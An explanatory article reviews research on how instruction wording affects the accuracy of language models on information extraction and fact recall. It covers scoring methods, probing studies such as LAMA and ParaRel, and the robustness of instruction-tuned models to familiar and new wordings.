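# How instruction wording changes the extraction accuracy of instruction-tuned models

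## What an instruction template is and how extraction is scored

Information extraction turns free text into structured records, such as the drugs in a clinical note or the sample size and effect in a scientific article. For decades, specialised systems did this work, each trained on hand-labelled examples of a single task. A general-purpose language model needs only a plain-language request, but two differently worded requests for the same list of drugs can produce different lists, or the same list in two formats that a scoring program treats differently. A model's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on how the instruction is worded.

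After pretraining, the first phase of its training, a language model only continues text. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model may well continue with similar questions about Germany and then Italy, while an instruction-tuned model answers that it is Paris (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Instruction tuning is further training on examples that pair an instruction with a good response, and it is the reason the wording of an instruction steers the model. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a model of 137 billion parameters, using more than 60 existing datasets rewritten as instructions. The paper then tested the model on kinds of task held back from training. The tests were zero-shot, meaning that the prompt held an instruction and an input but no solved examples. When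 the training was repeated on the same data without the instructions, the model did substantially worse on new tasks.

### Templates and paraphrases

Nobody writes a fresh instruction for each of a thousand notes. Researchers write one template, a fixed wording with a slot, and a program drops each note into the slot in turn. *The Prompt Report* (2024) describes a template as a function and each filled-in prompt as an instance of it. (The "chat template" that comes with most models is something else: a piece of code that wraps every message in markers for who sent it.) Here are three templates for one task, with the slot in braces:

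1. List every medication mentioned in the note below. Return a JSON array of drug names. Note: {note}
2. Go through this note and extract all the drugs it mentions. Return a JSON array of drug names. Note: {note}
3. Which medicines does the following note mention? Return a JSON array of drug names. Note: {note}

These are paraphrases because they describe the same task and the same output in different words. It is easy to change the task by accident when rewording an instruction. For example, a fourth instruction, "List the medications the patient is taking", would exclude a drug that the doctor stopped last week, so a model that follows it perfectly will score lower against the same reference list.

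Researchers who produce paraphrases in bulk write rules to prevent this kind of drift. Jiao, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Instruct and Extract*, had ChatGPT restyle extraction instructions, for example as a casual remark or a professional request, without changing the requested fields or the type of text. For *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of text labelling, the researchers told an OpenAI model to paraphrase prompts without adding information or changing the set of labels. Rules like these catch large changes, but they would not necessarily stop "mentioned" from becoming "taking".

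### One run, from template to score

The first step is to fill the slot in the template. The full prompt usually contains more than the one-line request. For example, *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) uses a description of the application, a short explanation of the task, the schema (the list of fields and allowed values that the extraction must fill in), one example of the expected output, and then the text itself.

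The model then generates its answer piece by piece. The sampling temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each piece, and researchers often set it to zero so that the model always takes the most probable continuation. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, used a temperature of zero and still ran their open-weight models three times each to see how stable the results were. Without a check like this, a difference between two templates may be due to chance.

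Next a program has to read, or parse, what the model wrote. Classification studies can skip this step by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to a few allowed labels. A list of drugs has no fixed set of answers, so the scorer has to work from the generated text, which may be unreadable. A polite opening sentence before the JSON (a plain-text format for structured data) is enough to break a strict parser. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) separates such failures from the milder errors of a missing field or a wrong value. Parsing failures can greatly lower a model's score. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) tested six models on 500 documents with a minimal prompt and counted unreadable output as a complete failure. One of them, Gemma-4, produced unreadable output for 98% of the documents. Everything the program could read was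 correct, so its precision was 1.0, but its recall was only 0.02.

Once the output is parsed, the scorer compares the returned items with reference items, which human annotators have usually marked in the same text. Tan and colleagues pair the two sets one to one, so that a model cannot get credit twice for naming the same thing in two ways. Under exact match, the strictest rule, a returned item is correct only if it is identical to the reference item, though "identical" can allow small differences. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026), for example, ignores upper and lower case in text and allows numbers a 5% margin.

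The last step is to calculate the score from three counts. True positives (TP) are returned items that match a reference item, false positives (FP) are returned items that match no reference item, and false negatives (FN) are reference items that no returned item matches.

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of returned items that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of right items that the model returned
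- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which also equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. A model that returned every word in the note would have perfect recall but an F1 near zero. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, which describes a classic benchmark for finding names in text, scores systems by F1 under exact match, and much of the field has kept this convention.

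A researcher scoring many notes can pool the counts from all of them, or compute F1 for each note and average the results, as Tan and colleagues do for each article. Suppose a model finds all ten drugs in one note and misses the only drug in another. Pooling gives an F1 of 0.95 and averaging gives 0.50 from the same output, so two studies that report F1 may not be reporting the same quantity.

Some clinical tasks require a yes-or-no judgement with a confidence score instead of a list. Studies of these tasks often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

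### Five drugs, two templates

A note lists metformin, lisinopril, atorvastatin, aspirin and warfarin. With template A, the model returns the first four by name and misses warfarin. With template B, it returns the same four but writes two of them as "atorvastatin 20 mg" and "aspirin 81 mg". The reference list contains only drug names, and the scorer requires an exact match.

| Template | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
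|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.44 |

Both lists name the same four drugs, but B's score is half of A's because each item with a dose counts as two errors. For example, "aspirin 81 mg" matches no reference item, so it is a false positive, and the reference item "aspirin" is left unmatched, so it is a false negative. Under this measure, leaving a drug out scores better than naming it with its dose. If the model had left out atorvastatin and aspirin, template B would have had a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57.

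The strict rule has a rationale, though its result here sounds perverse. Reference data for medication extraction commonly separate the drug from the dose. For example, *Recognition of medication information from discharge summaries using ensembles of classifiers* describes data from the 2009 i2b2 challenge, which has separate fields for medication, dosage, mode, frequency, duration and reason. The separation also matters when the output feeds another program. *Ontology-Based Medication Named Entity Recognition Using Pretrained Transformer Models* warns that if a system fails to split the substance from the dosage text next to it, any later attempt to map the drug to a standard code will go wrong. Template B's answer is therefore a real error for a database but a cosmetic one for a human reader, and a more lenient matching rule or a second model acting as judge would probably accept it.

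A single F1 for all fields can also hide differences between them. In *Integrating Natural Language Processing in Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services Research*, one system had a strict-match F1 of 0.98 for drug names, 0.92 for doses and 0.66 for medication actions. If one template extracted drug names better than another but medication actions worse, the two could still have the same overall F1.

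### What can differ between two templates

Two templates can score differently because of their wording, but also because they differ in layout, in the output format they request, or in the definitions or examples they add. A pure paraphrase changes only the wording.

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) isolate the effect of wording by writing three versions of the opening instruction line and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, including the input, the output format line and the final cue for the answer. They tested multiple-choice questions, sentiment and arithmetic, but the same design applies directly to extraction. Wording mattered most for mid-sized models (4 to 9 billion parameters) when the instruction asked for something unusual, such as the opposite of the true sentiment.

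Layout covers features such as line breaks, separators and capital letters. Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied only layout in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), and found accuracy differences of up to 76 points between equivalent layouts for LLaMA-2-13B. The median difference across their tasks and settings was 7.5 points, and the models are now old. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a later comparison of plain text, markdown, JSON and YAML prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which no layout was best everywhere and the stronger model was less sensitive to layout but still affected by it.

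The effect of the requested output format is harder to isolate because a prompt that demands detailed JSON is much longer than one that does not, and it also tells the model what to think about. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), which studies mathematics problems, therefore adds a long prose prompt that asks for the same content as the JSON prompt but leaves the form of the answer free. The gap between the short prompt and the long prose prompt measures the effect of the extra content, and the gap between the long prose prompt and the JSON prompt measures the effect of the format. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) uses a simpler design that crosses three phrasings with three response formats, making nine templates. Tenckhoff and colleagues compared five ways of obtaining JSON from 22 models and found that the choice of method mattered more than model size. The right method made the output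 of weaker models readable, but more of its values were wrong.

Adding definitions or examples to an instruction changes the information the model receives, which can raise or lower its accuracy. In *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with and without explanations of the technical terms in each task. For finding opinion words in laptop reviews, the explanations raised F1 from 0.46 to 0.51. For the hardest task, extracting events, participants and roles together, they lowered F1 from 0.17 to 0.04. Han and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt caused the drop. Solved examples were safer to add and generally raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.13.

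Accuracy also depends on how fully a template specifies the task. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that many reports of extreme sensitivity rest on prompts with no real instruction or no list of allowed answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% on average across ten such minimal prompts, but by only 2–3% across ten that stated the task properly. The pattern was less consistent for text classification, where full instructions sometimes scored lower and varied more, mostly with models that had not been instruction-tuned. Still, a large gap between templates is weak evidence about the effect of wording unless all of them are known to specify the task.

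Many studies vary several of these things together. The three "phrasings" in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) are a prose description, a version that has the model quote its evidence first, and a field-by-field questionnaire, so they differ in procedure as much as in wording. In a starker case, Gemma-4's F1 rose from 0.039 with the minimal prompt to 0.702 in the researchers' full pipeline. Very little of that gain can be attributed to phrasing, though the researchers credit all of it to prompt engineering. The pipeline also added synonyms for the relations, a structured system prompt and soft matching, and the starting score was low mostly because the output was unreadable.

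### Describing a set of scores

Suppose five templates for the drug task score F1 values of 0.89, 0.86, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.44 on the same notes. The gap between the best and worst scores is 0.45. The median, or middle value, is 0.84. The mean is 0.77, lower than four of the five scores. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.17. Without the lowest score, the mean is 0.85, the standard deviation is 0.03 and the gap is 0.09, while the median changes only from 0.84 to 0.85. A reader who sees only the gap cannot tell whether scores vary widely across all the templates or whether four are close together and one is low because the template's output broke the parser.

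The gap also depends on how many templates the researchers tried, since an extra template can widen it but never narrow it. For this reason, Sclar and colleagues, who call the gap the "performance spread", describe their figures from ten layouts per task as a lower bound. Gaps measured over different numbers of templates are therefore not comparable.

Wei and colleagues reported two figures for each dataset. The first is the mean score over their templates, up to ten per dataset, which indicates what a user could expect from a typical instruction. The second is the test-set score of the template that did best on a development set, which is separate data reserved for making such choices. Their headline result, that the tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, uses the second figure. Choosing the template on one set of data and scoring it on another avoids the inflation that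 comes from reporting the same score used to choose it. But choosing a template this way requires labelled data, so the mean is more relevant to a user who writes one instruction and never tests it.

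## Recovering facts from a model's memory with many templates

In fact recall, the model has no text to read and must answer from what it learned in training. When it fails, a researcher cannot tell whether it never learned the fact or the template failed to bring it out. The argument for trying many templates and reporting the best one came from this uncertainty.

### One handwritten sentence per relation

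*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) examines how many facts a language model picks up from its training text. Its test, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). The researchers wrote one template by hand for each relation, such as "[subject] was born in ___", and the model had to fill the gap. They counted a fact as known if the model's most probable word was correct.

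These models predate instruction tuning. The strongest of them, BERT, was trained to guess hidden words in Wikipedia articles and books, so it could fill a gap in a sentence without further instruction. To keep scoring simple, LAMA includes only answers that are a single vocabulary item, and every model chooses from the same list of about 21,000 items. The largest part of the test covers 41 relations and about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database. BERT-base got 31.1% of them right and the larger BERT-large got 32.3%. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22%.

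Petroni and colleagues noticed that, for some relations, other wordings worked better or worse than theirs. They therefore argued that their scores were a lower bound on the facts stored in the models. They compared this to querying a conventional database, where a query for "is-working-for" returns nothing if the fact is stored under "works-for".

### From 31% to 40%

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to tighten this lower bound on what a model knows in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* Let K be the share of facts the model has stored, and A(t) the share it gives correctly with template t. A(t) may be far below K, because a bad template can fail to retrieve stored facts. But if no template can retrieve a fact the model never learned, then A(t) ≤ K for every t, and the highest A(t) among many templates is the closest available estimate of K. On this reasoning, reporting the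 best template's score gives a more accurate measurement without overstating the model's knowledge.

"How Can We Know What Language Models Know?" generates candidate templates in two ways. The first searches Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact and keeps the words that connect them, which turns "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" into "x was born in y". The second paraphrases an existing template by machine-translating it into German and back. The paper keeps 40 templates per relation and measures each one's accuracy on Wikidata facts that do not overlap with the LAMA benchmark.

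Using only the template that did best on those separate facts raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%. Combining many templates, with a learned weight for each, raised it to 39.6%, the paper's headline figure. So most of BERT-base's gain came from combining templates rather than from finding one better wording. The best single template helped BERT-large more, raising its accuracy from 32.3% to 39.4%, and the weighted combination reached 43.9%.

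Some wording changes had large effects. Replacing "x plays in y position" with "x plays at y position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23 points, and replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y" raised it by 60. Jiang and colleagues also found that at least one template produced the right answer 52.6% of the time for BERT-base.

Because a few answers dominate some relations, the paper also reports accuracy calculated separately for each distinct answer and then averaged, so that "French" counts once however many people speak it. On this measure, the handwritten templates and the best single template for BERT-base both scored 22.8%. The three-point gain disappeared, which suggests that it came largely from common answers.

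### Templates that learn the answers

The inequality A(t) ≤ K holds only if all right answers come from the model's memory. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that a template tuned on other facts often fails this condition, even though learning that Dante was born in Florence doesn't reveal where John Donne was born. In LAMA, 60% of the answers for native language are French and 72% of the answers for continent are Antarctica. A template that pushes the model towards "Antarctica" for every subject would score 72% on continent without recalling anything.

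"Factual Probing Is [MASK]" compares increasingly aggressive methods of optimizing templates. AutoPrompt, an earlier method by Shin and colleagues, builds a template by repeatedly swapping in whichever words raise the score on training facts, and the results are mostly gibberish. OptiPrompt, the paper's own method, tunes the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model instead of choosing words. It reached 48.6% on LAMA with BERT-base, the highest score of any method in the comparison.

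One control used a simple statistical classifier instead of a language model. Trained on the same facts that the optimization methods used, the classifier learned which words in a subject's name go with which answers, for example that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. It got 24.6% of LAMA right.

Another control replaced BERT with a network of the same design but random parameters, which could not contain any facts. OptiPrompt still found templates that got 19.9% right on a reduced version of the test, compared with 50.8% for the trained BERT. AutoPrompt got nothing right with the random network, but on the trained BERT its template for the relation "position held" produced the answer "bishop" for every subject.

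Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA into 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. A fact is easy if the classifier, or a BERT with random parameters or random word representations, could get it right after training on other facts. The table shows the percentage BERT-base got right.

| Template | Hard facts | Easy facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.3 | 41.5 | 31.1 |
| Best single paraphrase | 25.6 | 47.0 | 34.1 |
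| AutoPrompt | 26.7 | 68.2 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0 | 75.6 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten templates by 27 points on easy facts and by 2 on hard ones. OptiPrompt gained almost 9 points on hard facts, so some of its improvement is probably better recall. The split between easy and hard facts is an imperfect test of recall, because a better classifier might guess some of the hard facts and BERT may well have stored many of the easy ones.

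Ordinary paraphrases can also raise accuracy mostly by changing the model's guesses. The handwritten template for "position held" was "x has the position of ___", and one of the paraphrases from Jiang's team only added the word "a" before the gap. BERT then answered "bishop" for 51% of subjects, up from 10%, when the true share is 27%. Accuracy on the relation doubled from 8% to 16%, but accuracy on the hard facts was 5.1% with either wording. For the religion relation, a paraphrase raised accuracy from 0.6% to 59.8%. Always giving the most common religion would score 53.7%, but accuracy on the hard facts also rose, from 1.4% to 35.6%. The overall score therefore doesn't show whether a large gain comes mostly from guesswork or from recall.

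*Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this literature, gives two explanations for the gains from optimizing templates. The optimized templates may resemble the model's pretraining text, or they may fit the distribution of answers in the test. Only the first explanation is compatible with the lower-bound argument.

### Nine ways of asking for the same fact

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether a model gives the same answer to different templates for the same fact, rather than looking for the best template. Their resource, ParaRel, contains 328 templates for 38 relations, about nine per relation, such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". Experts wrote or checked the templates by hand. For each fact, the researchers compared the model's answers for every pair of templates.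 They defined consistency as the percentage of pairs with matching answers, even if those answers were wrong. They calculated it for the 31 relations in which a subject has only one right answer, and made the task easier by letting the model choose only among the possible answers for that relation.

BERT-large agreed with itself on 61.1% of pairs. It placed the birth of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw in Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg depending on the template (Amsterdam is right). Its accuracy depends heavily on how one counts:

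- 48.1% of facts were right with the original LAMA template
- 65.7% were right with at least one template
- 29.5% were right with every template

Under the lower-bound argument, the figure to quote is 65.7%, the share of facts that BERT recovered with at least one of about nine templates. But some of those successes may be lucky guesses, which are more likely when wrong answers vary. For example, a model that knew nothing and guessed independently among ten equally likely answers would be right at least once in nine attempts 61% of the time. BERT's guesses are not independent, so the real inflation is surely smaller, but its answers did vary more for facts that no template recovered. Agreement across templates was 48.1% for those facts and 65.2% for the others.

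Agreement across templates doesn't prove that a model knows a fact either. A rule that always gives the most common answer agrees with itself 100% of the time but is right 23% of the time.

### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning, which shows a model many wordings of similar requests, was followed by only a small gain in the consistency of fact recall in one comparison. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) compared LLaMA-7b with ten versions of it tuned on different instruction datasets. On ParaRel, the original model's consistency was 81.9%, and the tuned versions ranged from 80.5% to 84.8%. The original's score varied by about 1.4 points (one standard deviation) with the surrounding context, and six of the tuned versions beat it by more than that. Accuracy changed little. It was 71.8% for the original and between 69.6% and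 73.6% for the tuned versions. They also used different surrounding prompts for the original and tuned models, which may account for part of the gain in consistency.

They looked inside the models for an explanation. According to an existing account of fact recall, a model gathers attributes of the subject, identifies the relation the sentence expresses, and then selects the attribute that fits. The tuned models gathered more relevant attributes, but there was no evidence that they represented the relation better. This is surprising because a paraphrase rewords the part of the sentence that expresses the relation.

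Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge*, tested twelve models, ten of them instruction-tuned, with seven paraphrases per fact. Their measure, MONITOR, uses the probability of the right answer and not just whether the model gives it. The starting point for each fact is the probability of the right answer when the prompt opens with that answer as a hint ("Switzerland. Which country is the location of Cunter?"). Then they measure the average distance from this starting point under the paraphrases without a hint (W), and under prompts that open with a wrong hint such as "England" (H). The score is

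MONITOR = average of √((W² + H² + W×H) / 3) ÷ average starting probability

and a lower score means a steadier model. Across the twelve models it correlated strongly with average accuracy (−0.85). Because the formula mixes wording with misleading hints, though, it cannot say how much of a model's unsteadiness comes from paraphrasing. Nor can it isolate instruction tuning, since the untuned models in the study are different models altogether. The untuned OPT-2.7b scored better (0.637) than the tuned BLOOMZ-3b (0.686).

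In the study's test of the relation between a place and its country, Vicuna-7b was right 35% of the time when completing a sentence and 73% when answering a question. Flan-T5-XXL showed the opposite pattern, with 51% for sentences and 31% for questions. Both models are instruction-tuned, and a researcher who tried only one form would misjudge at least one of them.

More recent work finds that the instability persists. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly between paraphrases, but the rate of mismatches, where a model was right on one wording and wrong on another, reached more than 23%. Accuracy can stay stable while many answers flip because gains and losses cancel out. For example, two templates can each get 60 questions out of 100 right, but a partly different 60. The models were often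 right on at least one paraphrase, which the paper takes as a sign that the knowledge is present but hard to retrieve. Like the earlier lower-bound argument, this inference needs a check for lucky guesses. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) more cautiously treats a right answer that turns wrong under paraphrase as a sign of instability, because it is difficult to determine directly whether a model knows a fact.

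Instruction tuning may also make some facts harder to recall. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, asked models for the areas of 100 places in several wordings and reported each model's best score. The untuned Gemma-3-27b got 88% right, while its instruction-tuned version got 59%, or 58% with the untuned model's sentence-completion format. The gap was only 8 points for the older Gemma-2-27b. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma-3 had forgotten facts, but a handful of failed wordings cannot establish that, because prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. Their stronger evidence comes from a more elaborate system they built around the tuned model, with solved examples and a yes-or-no check of each answer. It still did worse than the untuned model on all six relations they tested. This makes poor wording a less likely explanation,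 though the tuned model could still store the facts but rarely output them. They chose each model's best wording using the same 100 questions they report scores on, and they warn that the scores are "a little too high", especially for models whose scores vary a lot between wordings.

### When the best of many templates is a fair measure

The best template is a better guide to what a model has stored than an arbitrary one, as long as the researcher chose it on separate facts and checked that it does not work by steering the model to common answers. The researcher can check this by testing the template on a random network or, more simply, by comparing its score with that of always giving the most common answer. Comparing models also requires trying the same number of templates on each. The share of facts that at least one template recovers is at most a rough ceiling on what those templates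 could recover, because it uses the answer key to pick a template separately for each fact, which nobody can do in practice.

For a user who asks once and acts on the reply, the relevant figure for BERT-large is instead closer to the 48.1% from one ordinary template, or to 29.5% if the answer must stay correct under any rewording.

The lower-bound argument is much weaker for extraction from a given text. When a model has to find a drug named in a note, the answer is in the note, so there is no hidden store of facts to estimate, and a template that makes the model miss the drug is a worse template. The best template's score is fair if people will use that template and the score comes from notes that weren't used to choose it.

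## New wording against wording seen in training

Instruction tuning trains a model on many phrasings of many requests, so the model might handle a new phrasing about as well as a familiar one, or it might learn to respond better to the wordings in its training set than to others. To test this, researchers need to know which wordings were in the training set, and the training instructions were public for several models released between 2021 and 2023. The models tested had at most 13 billion parameters and newer models have long since surpassed them, so the results describe an early generation of instruction-tuned models.

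### Thirty-six students and 319 instructions

*Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), by Sun, Shaib and Wallace, compares instructions that a model saw in training with new ones. The new ones came from 36 graduate students in natural language processing, all with some experience of instruction-tuned models. For each task, twelve students each wrote the one instruction they would use, for a total of 319 instructions. The paper reports more than 80 tasks in its abstract and 75 in its conclusion. The main comparison uses 71 tasks: the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a mixed collection of language tasks.

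The familiar instructions came from the collections used to train three families of models. Flan-T5 and T0 were trained mostly on existing language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions, and Alpaca on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers. Sun and colleagues picked wordings general enough for any task of the same type, such as "Pick one category for the following text". They counted the allowed answer to which a model assigned the highest probability as its response, so no model lost points for unreadable output.

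The table shows the percentage of right answers, with the standard deviation across instructions in brackets. The last four columns show the drop from familiar to new wording by type of task, with negative numbers indicating a gain.

| Model | Familiar | New | Drop | MMLU | Other question answering | Yes/no | Several categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3 (1.7) | 54.2 (5.1) | 3.1 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
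| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4 (2.1) | 59.2 (5.2) | 2.2 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 (2.3) | 49.8 (2.8) | 2.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 11.4 | 0.6 |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1 (2.3) | 38.5 (4.7) | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 15.7 |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1 (2.3) | 43.9 (4.9) | 5.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 14.0 |

(The published table has 14.0 instead of 4.9 for Alpaca-13B. This is probably a slip, because every other overall standard deviation is the average of the four task types, and that average is 4.9 here.)

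Accuracy fell with new wording for all five models, by 3.8 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for every model except T0++. The introduction reports a drop of 6.9 points for Flan-T5-11B, as did the 2023 preprint, but the tables in both versions show a drop of 2.2 points.

The overall figures give each of the four task types equal weight, so the 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite account for three-quarters of the result. If every task counted equally, the drop for Flan-T5-11B would be about one point. The largest drops are also concentrated in particular task types. Alpaca-7B's accuracy fell from 32.1% to 16.4% on classification with several categories, and T0++ lost 11 points on yes/no questions and almost nothing elsewhere.

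Accuracy often depended more on which new instruction was used than on whether the instruction was new. On question answering outside MMLU, Flan-T5-11B scored 3.4 points lower on average with the new instructions, which students wrote, than with familiar ones. But the standard deviation was 8.5 points across the new instructions and 1.8 across the familiar ones, so some new instructions very likely gave higher accuracy than the average familiar one. The drop cannot be attributed to unfamiliar wording alone, because the students wrote their instructions for a particular task, while the familiar ones were generic.

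Sun and colleagues also tested summarisation and translation, which are closer to extraction because the model writes its own text. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, new wording lowered Flan-T5-3B's ROUGE-2 score, which measures the overlap in two-word sequences between a summary and a reference, from 41.5 to 32.3. BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words, stayed at 95.3. The summaries may therefore have changed more in phrasing than in content, although BERTScore is not very sensitive here and stayed between 92 and 97 for every model and dataset.

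### Wrong but familiar instructions

Sun and colleagues also gave Flan-T5-11B six kinds of instruction on seven BIG-bench datasets. One kind was familiar but wrong for the task. For a language identification task, for example, it asked the model to name the category that four words belong to.

| Instruction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Familiar, from the most similar training task | 60.5 |
| Familiar, from a quite different task | 57.4 |
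| New and correct, by the students | 56.8 |
| New and correct, by the task's designer | 56.4 |
| Nonsense | 39.3 |
| Familiar, from the most similar task, with "not" inserted | 30.0 |

Wrong but familiar instructions did about as well as correct but new ones. The paper concludes that they did better, but they led the students' instructions by only 0.6 points and were ahead on four of seven datasets. Even a tie is surprising, and one likely reason for it is that, in the printed example, the wrong instruction still introduced a list of possible answers, from which the model could have guessed much of the task.

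Sun and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the general type of task, such as classification, and not to the finer meaning of the instruction. But adding "not" to the instruction halved accuracy, presumably because the model often did the opposite of the original task and was marked against the original answers. This complicates their explanation, because one added word should have changed little if only a familiar pattern mattered. The effect varied a lot between datasets, with accuracy falling from 93.6% to 28.0% on recognising a speaker's intent, but only from 38.9% to 36.9% on identifying languages.

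### Model size and distance from familiar wording

Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and the performance gap between familiar and new instructions did not shrink steadily with size. Replacing the original LLaMA with Llama 2, a better starting model, in Alpaca's training narrowed the gap for three types of task and widened it for three others. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites the study as evidence that instruction-tuned models get worse with unfamiliar phrasing, but Sun and colleagues warn that much larger models might behave differently.

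The researchers explain the drop in accuracy by how far a new instruction lies from familiar ones in the model's internal representation, the long list of numbers that encodes what it has read. They recorded this list at the second-to-last layer as the model produced the first piece of its answer, then measured the distance from each new instruction to the nearest familiar one. For Flan-T5-11B, the average distance was 19.8 on MMLU, where accuracy fell by 0.5 points, and 37.9 on the other question-answering tasks, where it fell by 3.4. The two classification types were in between, with distances of 25.3 and 26.1 and drops of 2.0 and 2.8.

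Those are only four averages, and a finer plot was much less clear. Each extra unit of distance went with a further loss of about 0.2%, but the p-value was 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The correlation also doesn't show that distance causes the drop, since a harder or more unusual task might produce both.

### Relation extraction as a multiple-choice question

None of these tasks involves extracting information from a text into a set schema. The closest is relation extraction, which two studies examine. In this task, a model identifies the relation between two marked entities in a sentence. The standard prompt lists labels such as "per:city_of_birth" and "no_relation", and the model must return one of them.

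Zhang, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2023), in *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors*, noticed that relation extraction made up less than 0.5% of the tasks in the largest available instruction dataset. Question answering made up 12–15% of the tasks in two major collections. They therefore turned each relation label into a sentence, such as "[person] was born in the city [city]", filled in the names, and offered the sentences as options in a multiple-choice question that the model answered with a letter. Averaged over four datasets, F1 rose from 46.5 to 55.1 for Flan-T5-11B and from 47.6 to 55.8 for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, but fell from 22.3 to 14.9 for the older text-davinci-001.

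The new format also gives the model more information, because a full sentence explains a relation better than a label does. To check whether this caused the gain, Zhang and colleagues added the same explanations to the standard prompt for three OpenAI models. On TACRED, a standard relation dataset, the explanations changed F1 by +0.5, −3.9 and +1.7 points, while the multiple-choice format changed it by +8.6, +3.1 and +11.3. The explanations alone therefore do not account for the gain, which could come from the familiar task, the easier output or both.

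For Flan-T5-11B on TACRED, switching from the standard prompt to the multiple-choice format raised F1 from 49.9 to 54.5. Recall rose from 47.9 to 82.9, but precision fell from 52.1 to 40.6. The multiple-choice format would suit a researcher who wants to miss as little as possible, while one who fills a database without checking it might prefer the standard prompt.

Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, used both formats and added three new phrasings of each instruction, making four per format. They tested six models on 1,000 examples from each of the same four datasets. They call question answering a "seen" task and relation extraction an "unseen" one. These labels refer to the task, not the wording, so the new phrasings of the question may have been as unfamiliar to the models as those of the relation prompt.

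The table gives the mean F1 of Flan-T5-11B over the four wordings, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Dataset | Question answering | Relation classification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 53.2 (1.3) | 49.1 (2.4) | 4.1 |
| Re-TACRED | 66.8 (1.3) | 49.8 (3.8) | 17.0 |
| TACREV | 51.5 (0.6) | 51.3 (3.0) | 0.2 |
| SemEval | 35.0 (0.1) | 16.1 (3.0) | 18.9 |

The difference between the two means estimates the effect of the task format, and the standard deviation within a format reflects the effect of paraphrase. On Re-TACRED and SemEval, format mattered far more than paraphrase. On TACREV, format made almost no difference on average, but scores still varied with the wording of the classification prompt. With four wordings, a standard deviation of 3.0 implies a gap of between 5 and 9 points between the best and the worst. A researcher who tried one wording of each format on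 TACREV could easily have concluded that either format was better.

Something like this may have happened with the smaller Flan-T5-3B on TACRED. Zhang and colleagues used one wording of each format and found that question answering scored 2.7 points higher than relation classification. Ni and colleagues used four wordings and found that relation classification scored 4.1 points higher, although differences in the test examples may also have contributed to the reversal. Across all six models and four datasets, question answering had the higher mean in 18 of 24 comparisons.

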